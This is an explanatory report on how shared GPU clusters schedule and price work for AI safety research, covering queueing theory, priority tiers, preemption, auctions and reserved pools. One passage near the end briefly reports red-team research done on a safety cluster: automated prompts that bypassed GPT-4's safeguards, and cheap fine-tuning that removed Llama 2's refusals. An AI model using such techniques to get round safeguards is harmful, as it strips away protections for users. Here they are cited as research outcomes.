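Suppose a cluster has 64 GPUs. At noon, 24 are free, the other 40 are busy until 6 p.m., and the first job in the queue needs all 64. A student who asks for eight GPUs for two hours can start immediately, because the session will end by 2 p.m. If the student asks for eight hours to be safe, the session could last until 8 p.m. and delay the large job, so the student has to wait.

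Backfill works well only if requested walltimes are fairly accurate, and they usually aren't. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) analysed 7,399 jobs run over ten days in autumn 2024 on a Princeton University cluster with 319 A100s. Only about 20% of the requested walltimes were within a factor of two of the actual running time. Users have a reason to request too much time, since Slurm stops a job that reaches its limit. About a third of the jobs reached their limit anyway, although some users had planned for this by saving their progress.

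A student whose sessions last two hours can benefit when other users request extra time as a precaution. When a job scheduled for 24 hours finishes in six, it leaves an unexpected gap, and a short job is more likely to fit into it.

### Why waits rise so steeply

The simplest model of a queue, known as M/M/1, has one server, jobs that arrive at random and running times that vary at random around a mean. If ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy, the mean wait is

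wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × mean running time

At 70% load, a job waits 2.3 times the mean running time. At 90% it waits 9 times, and at 95% it waits 19 times. The wait more than doubles between 90% and 95% because the server has so little spare capacity to clear a backlog. After a busy morning, a server that averages 70% load has 30% of its time free to catch up, while one that averages 95% has 5%.

A cluster has many GPUs, so small jobs wait much less than this. With ten servers sharing one queue, the standard extension of the model gives a mean wait of about 0.7 running times at 90% load and 1.7 at 95%, so the wait still more than doubles. A job that needs many GPUs at once loses much of the benefit because it can't start when only one is free.

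Records from real machines fit this pattern. Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, studied two weeks of jobs on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. On its main group of older V100 chips in October 2025, an average of 61% of capacity was in use when jobs that started within 45 seconds arrived, compared with 89% for jobs that waited longer. Only 13% of jobs on these V100s waited more than 45 seconds, compared with 63% on the H100s, which were more than 90% occupied. These figures leave out large batches of identical jobs, and the link between occupancy and waiting was not significant for every type of chip.

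Wait times also depend on how many GPUs a job requests. On the Princeton cluster, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. A researcher who can fit a model onto one GPU may therefore save far more time in the queue than the extra GPUs would save in computing.

Evaluators can face another delay if they submit hundreds of identical jobs. Garénaux and Bodin found that such batches made up a large part of Jean Zay's workload, and that a job's wait usually rose steadily with its place in the batch. Fair share was probably not the cause, because its half-life on Jean Zay is 14 days and the delay disappeared between batches. Garénaux and Bodin suspect a separate mechanism that slows bulk submissions. But a limit on how many jobs one person can run at once would produce much the same pattern.

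Limits on the number of jobs per user are common. Empire AI allows each user 30 running jobs and 200 in total, so an evaluator with 100 tasks to run ten times each couldn't submit all 1,000 attempts as separate jobs at once. Submitting a few longer jobs that each work through a list of tasks would be better.

### How much the choice of rule matters

Zachariadis and colleagues simulated several scheduling rules for the *FAIR-Compute* study. They could not get job records from British operators on workable terms, so they used public records from June 2022 to May 2023 for Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in Indiana. Anvil was too lightly used for the rules to make much difference. The team therefore generated artificial jobs that resembled the real ones, packed them more tightly, and ran them on a simulated machine with 38,400 processor cores.

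| Rule, on the crowded artificial workload | Mean wait (minutes) | Mean slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 112.7 | 4.11 |
| Priority by job size | 81.1 | 1.86 |
| Tuned weights | 82.8 | 2.05 |
| Best schedule found with full knowledge | 83.5 | 1.76 |

Slowdown is the time from submission to completion divided by the running time, so a one-hour job that waits an hour has a slowdown of 2. The last row comes from a planner that was given details of every job in advance. It minimised a measure of delay other than mean wait, which is why two simpler rules could produce a shorter mean wait.

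The mean wait fell by more than a quarter when the scheduler stopped using first come, first served. The difference between 81.1 and 82.8 minutes means very little, since each figure comes from a single simulated workload. On the real Anvil record, when only about 25% of the machine was in use, every rule gave a mean wait of two to six minutes. A pool with spare capacity can use almost any rule without harming its users.

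The team also surveyed ten people about how users behave. Respondents reported that users regularly ask for more time than they need, which agrees with the Princeton data. The respondents were system administrators, facility managers, research engineers and policy staff, so their answers are little evidence of what researchers themselves think is fair.

In another simulation, the team shortened the running times of 20% of the jobs. The mean wait fell from 222 minutes to 195, but some unchanged jobs started later because the scheduler had reordered the queue. When the team kept the original order, the mean wait fell further, to 173 minutes. One user's running time can therefore affect how long many other users wait. The team did not test what happens when users deliberately misreport their needs, although the study discusses this at length.

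**Deadlines.** The team gave each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value. First-come, first-served scheduling finished 341 on time, with a mean wait of 557 minutes. The planner with full knowledge of future jobs finished all 500 on time, but its mean wait was 1,055 minutes because it delayed jobs with distant deadlines. Giving priority to jobs with deadlines did not help, as only 340 finished on time. Part of the gap is unavoidable because real schedulers lack full information about future jobs. But operators who judge a pool by its average wait could easily miss how badly it serves evaluators.

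**Sharing between sites.** The final experiment linked a busy machine to a quiet one. When each job could go wherever it would finish soonest, the mean wait fell from 127.8 minutes to 4.0. When both machines were busy, it fell from 133.8 to 51.3, because they were rarely overloaded at the same time. With one busy machine and one quiet one, a rule that protected the receiving machine's own users gave a mean wait of 9.0 minutes and moved far fewer jobs. Zachariadis and colleagues favour some such protection, but they didn't measure whether local users suffered without it.

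Moving jobs is harder in practice than in the simulation, which did not model data transfers or separate logins. Copying 8 terabytes of saved activations over a 1-gigabit connection takes about 18 hours. AIRR's two machines also use chips from different makers, so a team might have to rebuild and retest its software before switching. An evaluation that needs only a model and a list of tasks would be much easier to move.

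### Interactive work

If each of Project A's 200 sessions waited 82.8 minutes, the student would spend 276 hours waiting to do 400 hours of work. Under first come, first served, the wait would total 376 hours. These totals are only illustrative, because the simulated workload was artificially crowded and based on a different machine and different kinds of job.

The Princeton figures are worse. If every eight-GPU session waited two days, the student could complete fewer than 90 of the 200 in six months. That is probably too pessimistic, because a two-hour session is easier to backfill than most multi-GPU jobs. The median also comes from just 343 such jobs. But even a short wait is a problem if the student doesn't know when it will end, because a session that starts during a seminar may be half over before they notice.

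*Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to the way supercomputer centres justify their cost. Many aim to keep over 95% of a machine reserved, which requires a queue of jobs ready to fill every gap. But interactive users need a few idle nodes when they arrive. Some centres have lowered their targets or stopped counting certain idle nodes.

The usual compromise is a small partition, a group of nodes with its own rules. Many centres have one for testing code, with a time limit of between 30 minutes and two hours. Short limits help because nodes become free more often. If ten nodes are all running two-hour jobs, one becomes free every 12 minutes on average, compared with about every five hours for 48-hour jobs. Project A's sessions would just fit within a two-hour limit, but these partitions often have too few GPUs for someone who needs eight.

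Another approach is to let interactive jobs go first. Tufts University allows each user one interactive job that takes priority over ordinary ones (*Tufts HPC Partitions and Limits*). This suits the student well, who needs only one session at a time.

According to Reuther and colleagues, computing centres consistently find that reserving less than 10% of their nodes is enough for most interactive users. This finding comes from practitioners' experience rather than an experiment, and they also discuss what to do when 10% is too little.

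Ten percent of Isambard-AI is about 545 GPUs. If the operators kept half of those free so people could start quickly, the other half could run 34 sessions like Project A's at once, or serve around 90 such students over a 40-hour week. The idle half would be 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, worth about £2.2 million at the 94 pence per GPU-hour implied by the machine's purchase price. Running short jobs on the idle GPUs overnight would recover some of that value.

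Interactive computing is still a small part of what public pools provide. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the programme's cloud machines, which offer interactive access, accounted for about 120 million credits of use, compared with about 2,600 million for batch jobs, which run without the user present. Researchers can only use what the pools offer, so these figures don't show that they prefer batch jobs.

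### Paying for idle time

Like IT4Innovations, most pools charge for occupancy (time reserved) rather than utilisation (time spent on useful work). If Project A's GPUs compute for 30 minutes of each two-hour session and sit idle while the student reads results and edits code, the pool charges the project for 3,200 GPU-hours when it has used 800. The idle hours also count against the student's fair share. A batch job that did the same computing without stopping would be charged a quarter as much.

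Charging for idle time on a reserved GPU makes sense because nobody else can normally use that GPU, and people would hold on to GPUs all day if idle time were free.

Batch jobs also waste a lot of GPU time. Boston University (2026) reports that users of one of its GPU pools reserved 49,437 GPU-hours between July and September but used only 26,601, or 54%. They had reserved 60% of the pool's capacity, so only about a third of the total capacity was used.

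Even these figures can overstate utilisation, depending on how a pool measures it. A common tool reports a GPU as fully busy if a program is using one of its 108 processing units. Using a more precise measure, Sheinberg and colleagues found that the Princeton cluster used 29% of its GPU computing power overall, despite the long queues. Half of the jobs averaged below 5%.

This suggests that several small jobs could share a GPU. Some Nvidia chips can be split into up to seven separate slices. Under GRNET's *billing policy*, which covers the Greek national supercomputer, a whole A100 costs 32 units an hour, and slices with 10, 20 or 40 gigabytes of memory cost 4, 8 or 16. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so a student could load one on the 20-gigabyte slice for a quarter of the price of a whole A100, with a little memory left for the experiment. Slices don't help a student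 whose model fills eight GPUs.

Programs can also share a GPU without splitting it. Byun, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Sharing with Triples Mode*, ran 24 small training jobs on a machine with two GPUs. Running them all together was about ten times as fast as running them one after another. With 12 larger jobs, running six at a time was 2.6 times as fast. The comparison with one-at-a-time runs overstates the benefit of sharing, because those runs left the second GPU idle. Using both GPUs without sharing made the larger jobs 1.85 times as fast, so sharing added only about 40% more speed.

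The main danger of sharing a GPU between jobs is running out of memory. When Byun and colleagues tried running 48 small jobs at once, 21 failed. They share GPUs only between jobs from the same user, which avoids the security problems of mixing different people's work. This would suit a researcher training many small sparse autoencoders, as long as they all fit in memory.

### A start date for Project B

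Project B needs 64 GPUs on a particular day, and an ordinary queue can't guarantee that. Slurm can show an expected start time, but that time changes whenever a job finishes early or someone with a higher priority joins the queue. By default, backfill schedules only one day ahead.

A reservation solves this by setting aside particular GPUs from a fixed time. Slurm puts jobs with reservations ahead of others before it compares ordinary priority scores. Reuther and colleagues point out that users have to know about the work in advance, so reservations can't be used for many emergencies. Two weeks' notice should be enough, though. If jobs are limited to two or three days, everything running when the developer announces the release will finish well before the reservation begins.

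The team still has to persuade the operators, who risk leaving the GPUs idle if the developer delays the release. Each day that 64 GPUs sit idle wastes 1,536 GPU-hours, almost half of Project A's total requirement. Short jobs could use some of that time if the operators allowed it.

Without a reservation, the team should split the evaluation into smaller jobs rather than request all 64 GPUs at once. Its tasks are independent, so if the model fits on eight GPUs, the team can submit eight separate jobs and begin as soon as the first one starts. The evaluation may start slowly, but it won't have to wait for 64 GPUs to be free at the same time.

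Walltime limits force teams to split long runs into several jobs. Perlmutter, a large American supercomputer, stops jobs after 48 hours, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025). Tufts has the same limit and restricts each user to 12 GPUs in its ordinary partitions. Under a 48-hour limit, 14 days of work takes at least seven jobs in a row, and each job after the first has a fair-share score lowered by the earlier ones. At Michigan State's settings, the team's score would reach zero before the first job ended.

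The team could submit all seven jobs at the start and tell Slurm to run them in order, but the later jobs would not gain priority for age while they waited for earlier ones to finish.

These interruptions are especially awkward when a team is testing agents. Teams usually run a model server, a program that keeps the model in GPU memory and answers requests from many agents at once. When the server reaches its walltime, every agent loses its connection, and the team has to start another server, reload the model and resume or repeat the unfinished tasks. The server also keeps its GPUs reserved while agents wait for a web page to load or a program to compile. Reuther and colleagues argue that answering within seconds requires a permanent service that scales with demand, which an ordinary batch queue doesn't provide.

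### Large training runs

A Project C run takes about 78 hours on 256 GPUs, so under a 48-hour limit the team would have to save its progress partway through and queue again. Ten runs would require at least 20 waits for 256 GPUs.

Jean Zay has 1,456 H100s and keeps more than 90% of them occupied, so fewer than 146 are free on average. To start Project C, the scheduler has to hold GPUs as other jobs finish until it has all 256. If they become free steadily over ten hours, this leaves up to 1,280 GPU-hours idle, about 6% of what a full run uses. Backfill can use that time for short jobs. The idle time would be enough for 80 of Project A's sessions, provided the student asked for two hours and was at the keyboard when the GPUs became free.

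## Priority tiers, reserved shares and bidding

An ordinary queue gives Project B's evaluation, which has to be ready around a model's release, about the same priority as a training run that could wait until next month. Operators can move some jobs forward, and so delay others, in four ways: they can charge extra for priority, reserve part of the machine for chosen users, let users bid, or sell time at a discount on condition that they can take it back.

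### What priority costs everyone else

The single-server queue from the previous section shows how much the others lose. At 90% load, under first come, first served, jobs wait 9 times the mean running time. Suppose that jobs making up 10 percentage points of that load now go to the front, though they don't interrupt a job that is already running. If ρ is the total load and ρ₁ is the favoured part of it, the mean waits, in running times, are

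favoured jobs: ρ / (1 − ρ₁)

other jobs: ρ / ((1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ))

Favoured jobs wait 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 running time, and the others wait 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.1) = 10. Priority shortens each favoured job's wait by eight running times and lengthens each ordinary job's wait by one. There are eight ordinary jobs for every favoured one, so the average wait stays at 9 running times.

| Favoured share of the load, in points out of 90 | Favoured jobs wait | Other jobs wait |
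|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 12.9 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 22.5 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 45.0 |

Letting a small field go first delays other users very little. Ten copies of each example project would use about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, or 4.7% of what Isambard-AI can supply. If all of that work had priority on a machine at 90% load, everyone else's average wait would rise from 9 to about 9.4 times the average job's running time. Giving priority to a large group delays other users much more and helps the group's own members less.

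The example assumes that favoured jobs are no longer than the others, but Project C's runs are longer and larger than most, so they would delay other users more. It also assumes that the favoured work was already in the queue. If a safety tier attracted enough new work to raise the load by 5 percentage points, to 95%, ordinary jobs would wait 22 running times. Most of that increase comes from the extra load, since the average wait at 95% is 19 running times even without priority.

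A job with priority still has to wait for running jobs to finish, which takes longer on a small machine. If jobs on a full Isambard-AI lasted 24 hours on average and ended evenly through the day, about 227 GPUs would become free every hour. Project B could collect its 64 GPUs in 17 minutes and Project C its 256 in a little over an hour. On a cluster of 320 GPUs, the same projects would need about 5 and 19 hours respectively.

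### Charging extra for urgent jobs

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which runs Perlmutter, gives projects an allocation and deducts more of it for urgent jobs. According to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, an hour in the regular class uses one hour of allocation. An hour in the higher-priority premium class uses two, or four once a project has used 20% of its allocation on premium jobs.

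The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), also in the United States, deducts 1.5 hours for each hour used by premium jobs and 0.7 for jobs whose users accept lower priority, according to its *Job submission queues and charges*. Both centres discount preemptible jobs, which they can stop to make room for others.

The table shows how many GPU-hours of allocation each project would need at these prices. NERSC and NCAR mainly serve energy and climate research, so they might not admit the projects at all.

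| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular priority | 3,200 | 21,504 | 200,000 |
| NCAR premium | 4,800 | 32,300 | 300,000 |
| NERSC premium | 10,700 | 71,700 | 667,000 |
| NERSC preemptible | 3,200 | 6,000 | 57,700 |
| NCAR preemptible | 640 | 4,300 | 40,000 |

The NERSC premium figures assume that the 20% threshold counts hours after the surcharge. The preemptible figures assume that longer work runs in uninterrupted 48-hour jobs.

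Premium is suitable for occasional emergencies, but NERSC's rising charge rate means that regular use quickly uses up an allocation. If Project A's student had an allocation of 3,200 GPU-hours and ran every session as a premium job, the hours would run out after 60 sessions instead of 200. NERSC's interactive class would suit the student better because it has high priority at the regular rate and allows up to four nodes (16 GPUs) for up to four hours, which is more than each session needs.

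Project B could use premium for its first 48 hours, then switch to regular jobs. That would increase the GPU-hours it is charged by 3,072, or 14%. The later jobs would wait in the regular queue, but the team would have its first results within days of the release.

### The congestion charge

NERSC charges the same premium rate at three in the morning as on a busy afternoon, when a job that jumps the queue delays far more people. Economists who study queues recommend a congestion charge equal to the cost of the delay that a job imposes on everyone else.

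*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) gave the first full mathematical version of the argument. In Naor's model, people arrive at a single server, see the length of the queue, and decide whether to join. Suppose each job is worth $10 to its owner, each hour between submission and completion costs the owner $1, and jobs run for an hour on average. Someone who finds nine jobs ahead expects their own to finish in ten hours, which is just worth it, so they join. They don't consider the people who arrive later and have to wait behind them.

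If jobs arrive at 90% of the rate the server can handle, Naor's formulas show that users as a group would do best if newcomers left whenever four jobs were already in the system. A toll of between $5 and $6 would achieve this. It would turn away about 16% of jobs, compared with 5% without a toll, and raise the combined net benefit, including the toll money, by 26%. An operator maximizing revenue would charge $8. Naor proved that such operators generally set the toll higher than the level that maximizes the combined net benefit.

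Mendelson (1985), in *Pricing Computer Services*, applied the idea to computing centres and derived the charge for an extra job:

charge = v × λ × dW/dλ

Here v is the cost of an hour's delay, λ is the number of jobs that arrive per hour, and W is the average time from submission to completion. The last factor is how much W grows as more jobs arrive. In the single-server queue, one extra job of average length delays other users by a total of ρ / (1 − ρ)² running times, which is about 8 at 70% load, 90 at 90% and 380 at 95%. At 90% load, the job's owner spends only about 10 running times in the system, and so experiences only about a tenth of the total delay the job causes.

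Mendelson concluded that free access leads to overcrowding because waiting deters people too little. As evidence, he compared Dartmouth College, whose computer was free to use, with a similar system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dartmouth's machine did about 30% more computing, but its users spent over three times as many hours at their terminals. Mendelson inferred that the average delay at Dartmouth was about 2.5 times as long. The comparison covers only two sites and depends on the systems being as similar as Dartmouth's own staff believed.

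Operators often can't tell whose work is urgent. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, derived prices for different priority classes that lead users to choose the right class on their own.

Suppose jobs in the two-class queue run for an hour on average, and an hour's delay costs $20 for urgent jobs, which use 10% of the machine's time, and $2 for ordinary jobs, which use 80%. The congestion charge is then about $200 for a priority job and $180 for an ordinary one. Both charges are high because each job takes up the whole machine. Paying the extra $20 for priority saves nine hours, which are worth $180 to an urgent user and $18 to an ordinary user. Only urgent users have reason to pay, so nobody has to check whether users are telling the truth about their urgency.

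Naor's argument holds only if one person's gains and losses can be added to another's, and if the operator can redistribute the money it collects or spend it on something useful. In a real pool, pricing favours users with larger budgets, as cost recovery does, even if a poorer user's work is more urgent.

Pools can avoid this by charging in hours of allocation, as NERSC does, but people are careless with a currency they can't spend elsewhere. A project whose unused hours will expire next week loses nothing by spending four of them on one hour of computing. Mendelson warned that such "funny money" budgets, unpredictable demand and the difficulty of valuing researchers' time make pricing difficult in research centres.

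Charges that vary with demand can still help users who have some choice about when to run. NERSC once halved the charge for all GPU jobs until the end of September to encourage people to use their hours early, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Offers Nvidia A100 Nodes at 'Half Price'*. That would have suited Project C, which can run its jobs at any point in six months, but it would have helped Project B only if a developer had released a model in September.

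### Cheap time that the operator can take back

Preemption lets urgent jobs start without waiting for running ones to finish. In the two-class example, if interrupted jobs resume exactly where they stopped, preemption cuts the favoured jobs' wait from 1 running time to 0.11 and raises the others' wait only from 10 to 10.1. The main drawback of preemption is therefore the work that interrupted jobs lose, and how much they lose depends on the kind of work.

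NERSC doesn't interrupt preemptible jobs during their first two hours, which it charges at the regular price. After that, it charges a quarter of the regular price on GPU nodes. Project A's sessions last exactly two hours, so they would never be interrupted but would get no discount. NERSC also has a free class for projects that have used up their allocation. These jobs have very low priority, but once they start, they can't be interrupted for two hours. A student who had run out of hours could keep working this way if they were available whenever a session started.

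Project B could save more than 70% of its hours, and would lose only the tasks in progress if it were interrupted. The team would still risk missing its deadline, because interruptions are most likely when the machine is busy.

Project C's team has to decide how often to save its progress. Saving often takes time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after an interruption. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReclaimNet*, build on a standard formula for the best interval:

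interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between interruptions)

If saving takes three minutes and interruptions come every 12 hours on average, the team should save about every 66 minutes. Saving and repeated work would together take about 9% of the running time, which is small compared with the discount. Waiting for another 256 GPUs after every interruption could be a bigger problem.

Jia and colleagues also studied sharing like that on condo nodes, where owners lend out GPUs and can reclaim them at any moment. They ran their system for two months on 54 machines in four university campus buildings, where average GPU use was below 35%. In 42% of cases, owners gave no notice before taking a machine back. These unannounced reclaims clustered between 11:30 and 13:00 and between 17:30 and 20:00, so a student in Project A's position would do better to work in mid-morning or mid-afternoon.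 The system lost 66% less work than Slurm's usual method of stopping and requeuing jobs.

*GPUnion* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that gave owners the same control. Li and colleagues report 30% higher GPU use and 40% more interactive sessions, and their software moved 94% of jobs when an owner withdrew a machine. Both teams were testing their own software on campus networks, and many of the GPUs in Jia and colleagues' trial were gaming cards. Their results are good evidence that idle lab GPUs could support small interpretability studies, but provide little evidence about a run on 256 GPUs.

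### Who has reserved access now

A reserved share gives chosen users part of the machine, however long the queue is. In July 2025 the UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* divided AIRR among general users, scientific research on national missions, and two government bodies with dedicated access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its share to evaluate models, search for weaknesses in them and analyse risks from the most advanced AI. The Sovereign AI Unit uses its share to back British AI companies. Each body decides who uses its share.

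The government does not appear to have published the size of either share. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister promised both bodies dedicated access but gave no figure, and techUK, a trade association, said at the time that the new allocation model needed more detail. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) mentions AISI's work on Isambard-AI but does not say how much of the machine AISI uses.

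The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports a limit of one million GPU-hours per start-up on Sovereign AI awards, and names six companies that would receive computing time alongside the fund's first investment. If all six received the maximum and used it within a year, they would use about 13% of Isambard-AI's capacity for that year. The companies' products include a coding assistant, software for running AI more cheaply, and automated labs for designing microbes.

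In the programme's first three months, more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 17 months of Isambard-AI's full capacity, though applicants for free compute have reasons to ask for more than they need. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute available to its start-ups but didn't state the original amount, so outsiders can't work out how much is left for everyone else.

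None of the three example projects could easily get compute from these shares. AISI could bring in any of them as a partner, but only if it wanted the results for its own work. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page lists "trust & assurance" among the areas eligible for compute, so a start-up that tests AI systems might qualify. Applicants must also have a plan to grow and a substantial need for compute. Project A's student and Project B's nonprofit are not start-ups. A company running Project C could have made a case for 200,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of the maximum award, but the first round has closed.

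The roadmap does say that AIRR will respond quickly to urgent needs, including security scenarios, so the government might make room for Project B if the new model seemed dangerous. But an evaluator often can't show that a model is dangerous until after testing it.

Some centres favour very large jobs. NERSC halves the charge for regular GPU jobs that use at least 128 nodes, or 512 GPUs. *Big Jobs Discount, Retroactive to January Now on Perlmutter* (Hartman-Baker, 2024) gives the example of a job that uses 2,000 node-hours and is charged for 1,000. The American government's "leadership" supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne also favour jobs that fill much of the machine, since smaller jobs can run elsewhere.

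Project C's runs use 256 GPUs, half the number needed for NERSC's discount. If the team doubled the number of GPUs, NERSC would charge it fewer GPU-hours as long as the runs got any faster. With perfect scaling, each run would take 39 hours instead of 78, and the whole project would use 100,000 GPU-hours of its allocation. If the runs were only 1.5 times as fast, they would use a third more GPU time, but NERSC would still charge the team a third less. The discount can therefore reward inefficient use of GPUs. Interpretability and evaluation work rarely qualifies for it because such work rarely needs 512 GPUs at once.

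A reserved block wastes computing time when its users leave it idle. Suppose AIRR kept 64 GPUs, or 1.2% of Isambard-AI, for urgent evaluations. The block could run 26 projects like Project B a year, one after another. If evaluators used it half the time, about 280,000 GPU-hours a year would go unused unless other people could run preemptible jobs there. Reserving the block but allowing preemptible jobs on it gives evaluators a start date and loses little computing time. This arrangement would still fail if two developers released models in the same week and both evaluations needed all 64 GPUs.

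### Bidding for computer time

Bidding for shared computer time dates back to at least 1968, when the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction in which the price of time moved with demand. Managers could set users' relative priority so that more important projects got better access. The auction also avoided the swings in use that were common when centres allocated time monthly. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, a later study of computing markets, reports that users of the computer, a PDP-1, gradually learned how to bid.

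*Flexible Pricing of Computer Services* (Smidt, 1968) proposed that university computing centres vary their prices with demand. Most centres charged the average cost and paid little attention to how fast users got their results. When a centre had spare capacity, its prices were high and its machine was under-used, a problem that cost recovery still causes today.

Other centres soon became dissatisfied with tokens. In 1974, users of SUMEX, a shared computer at Stanford University, had to decide how to divide its time, and Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, recommended three priority classes instead of tokens. On an earlier Stanford system, staff had been reluctant to cut off users who ran out of tokens, especially those whose expected grants had fallen through. Under Levinthal's plan, users in the lower classes could log on only when the machine wasn't too busy.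 He called delay "a deadly form of denial" but thought it was easy to administer.

Later researchers built automated markets. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) let programs buy time on idle workstations, and programs given more money had higher priority. *Tycoon* lets users bid from a limited budget of credits and divides each machine in proportion to the bids. If one group bids 6 credits an hour for a 64-GPU machine and another bids 2, they get 48 GPUs and 16. When a third group bids 8, the first two drop to 24 and 8.

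Shares that change like this would suit Project B's independent tasks fairly well, but Projects A and C need a fixed number of GPUs.

Google tried an auction for larger and more stable amounts of computing. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* describes how its teams bid for quotas, which limit how much each team can use at each site. The operator sets starting prices based on how busy each resource is, then runs a clock auction, raising prices until demand no longer exceeds supply. Preliminary results suggested several advantages over the old method, including that teams could redesign their software to use cheaper resources. Google's teams all work for one company, which can decide how much each has to spend, so their situation is much closer to the conditions of Naor's argument than that of a public pool whose users range from students to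 start-ups.

In theory, bidding can work as well as a perfectly chosen price. *Decentralized regulation of a queue* (1995) proves that when all users' jobs have the same distribution of running times, bidding for priority produces the right number of jobs in the right order. *Alternative Mechanisms of Allocating Computer Resources Under Queueing Delays* (Whang, 1990) found that several methods, including Mendelson's charges and an exchange market, lead to equivalent prices. AI jobs vary much more than the first result allows, from Project A's short sessions to Project C's long runs.

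A public pool could give every group the same number of tokens to bid with, so that wealth doesn't decide who goes first. Access would then depend heavily on the rules for saving tokens. Project B needs to save for months and spend everything in a fortnight, which it can't do if tokens expire each month. If tokens never expire, many groups may save them for the same busy weeks before a conference deadline and bid up the price.

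A pool can't store unused GPU-hours, so an auction usually sells them shortly before they would be used. If the pool sold one day at a time, Project B would also have to win 14 auctions in a row, and a rival who knew the project's deadline could make the last few very expensive.

### Would people relabel ordinary work as safety research?

If safety research went to the front of the queue, other researchers would have a reason to describe their work as safety research. At 90% load, with favoured work making up 10 of those 90 percentage points, the label cuts a job's wait from 10 running times to 1. Each group that adopts the label waits less and makes everyone without it wait longer. Once favoured work reaches 80 of the 90 points, other researchers who still describe their work honestly wait 45 running times. If everyone adopts the label, they all wait 9 running times, the same as without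 the tier.

Designers of computing markets expect people to behave this way. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* argues that users can't set their own priorities, because each has a strong incentive to ask for the highest one. It also argues that having administrators set them is slow and prone to error. NERSC reserves one of its high-priority classes for Jupyter notebooks and monitors it for unauthorised use. This suggests its staff consider misuse a real possibility, though it doesn't show how often misuse happens.

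"Safety" is also a much vaguer label than "Jupyter notebook", so many researchers could truthfully apply it to their work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more profitable.

Supporters of a safety tier can reply that a pool can check what a project produces. This works best for Project B, whose team can name the model, publish a report on its dangerous abilities, and show job records that match the tests. It works less well for Project A, because an honest interpretability study may end in 200 failed sessions and no paper. For Project C, the scheduler's records are weak evidence, since training a language model to study deception produces much the same records as training a commercial one. A reviewer would have to read the experimental plan and check later that the team had made the comparisons it promised.

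Random audits take less work than checking every project, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that relabelling a project as safety research saves a team time worth £500 and the pool audits one project in ten. The team then gains from cheating on average unless the penalty is worth more than £5,000, or about half the value of a full Gateway award. Losing the priority is not enough, because a dishonest team was never entitled to it. The pool would have to cancel some of the team's ordinary hours or bar it from the next round. Auditors would also need to allow for honest disagreement about what counts as safety research, or cautious researchers might not apply.

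Levinthal's plan for SUMEX classified projects as well as people, so a user with a top-priority project could have other projects in a lower class. In safety research, this safeguard would stop a well-known lab from using its reputation to get priority for all its work.

The pool can also limit the size of the tier. If favoured jobs may take up at most 5 percentage points of a 90% load, other users' average wait can't rise above about 9.5 times the average job's running time, however many people misuse the label. Relabelling would then mainly hurt real safety projects, which would have to compete with falsely labelled jobs for the same 5 points. Safety researchers would therefore have the strongest reason to want good audits, while other users would have little to complain about.

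## Pools and hosted models reserved for safety research

A safety tier on a general machine works only if someone checks which projects belong in it. Some funders instead give safety researchers a cluster of their own, credits to spend elsewhere, or access to a model that is already running.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for machine learning safety research. Access is free and a dedicated team supports users, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. Running continuously, the cluster could supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, a little under 5% of what Isambard-AI can. Renting that many hours at the median commercial price of $1.94 per A100-hour would cost about $4.4 million.

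One team that used the cluster found a way to automatically generate prompts that bypassed GPT-4's safeguards. Another showed that training costing a few hundred dollars could cut Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful requests to below 1%. CAIS also lists papers on detecting Android malware, so even those who run a pool reserved for safety research have to decide how broadly to define safety research.

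Access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster has become harder to get. In April 2025, CAIS was not accepting applications, and its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. By September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. CAIS's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still listed the cluster among its programmes in November 2026.

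According to the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*, the principal investigator, usually a professor, has to contact the administrators, so a student can't apply alone. Approved users get an account and can then open an interactive GPU session with one command.

### Credits and donated GPU time

Unlike AIRR's Gateway awards, AISI's compute comes with grant money. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Amazon Web Services (AWS) pledged up to £5 million in cloud credits for the project's researchers. At £2 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the CAIS cluster can supply in a year.

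Companies donate GPU time to NAIRR too, but most of it is for AI research in general. Voltage Park offered its million H100 hours for work in fields including health and climate science. NAIRR was supporting more than 440 projects at the time, so an equal split would have given each about 2,300 GPU-hours, less than Project A needs.

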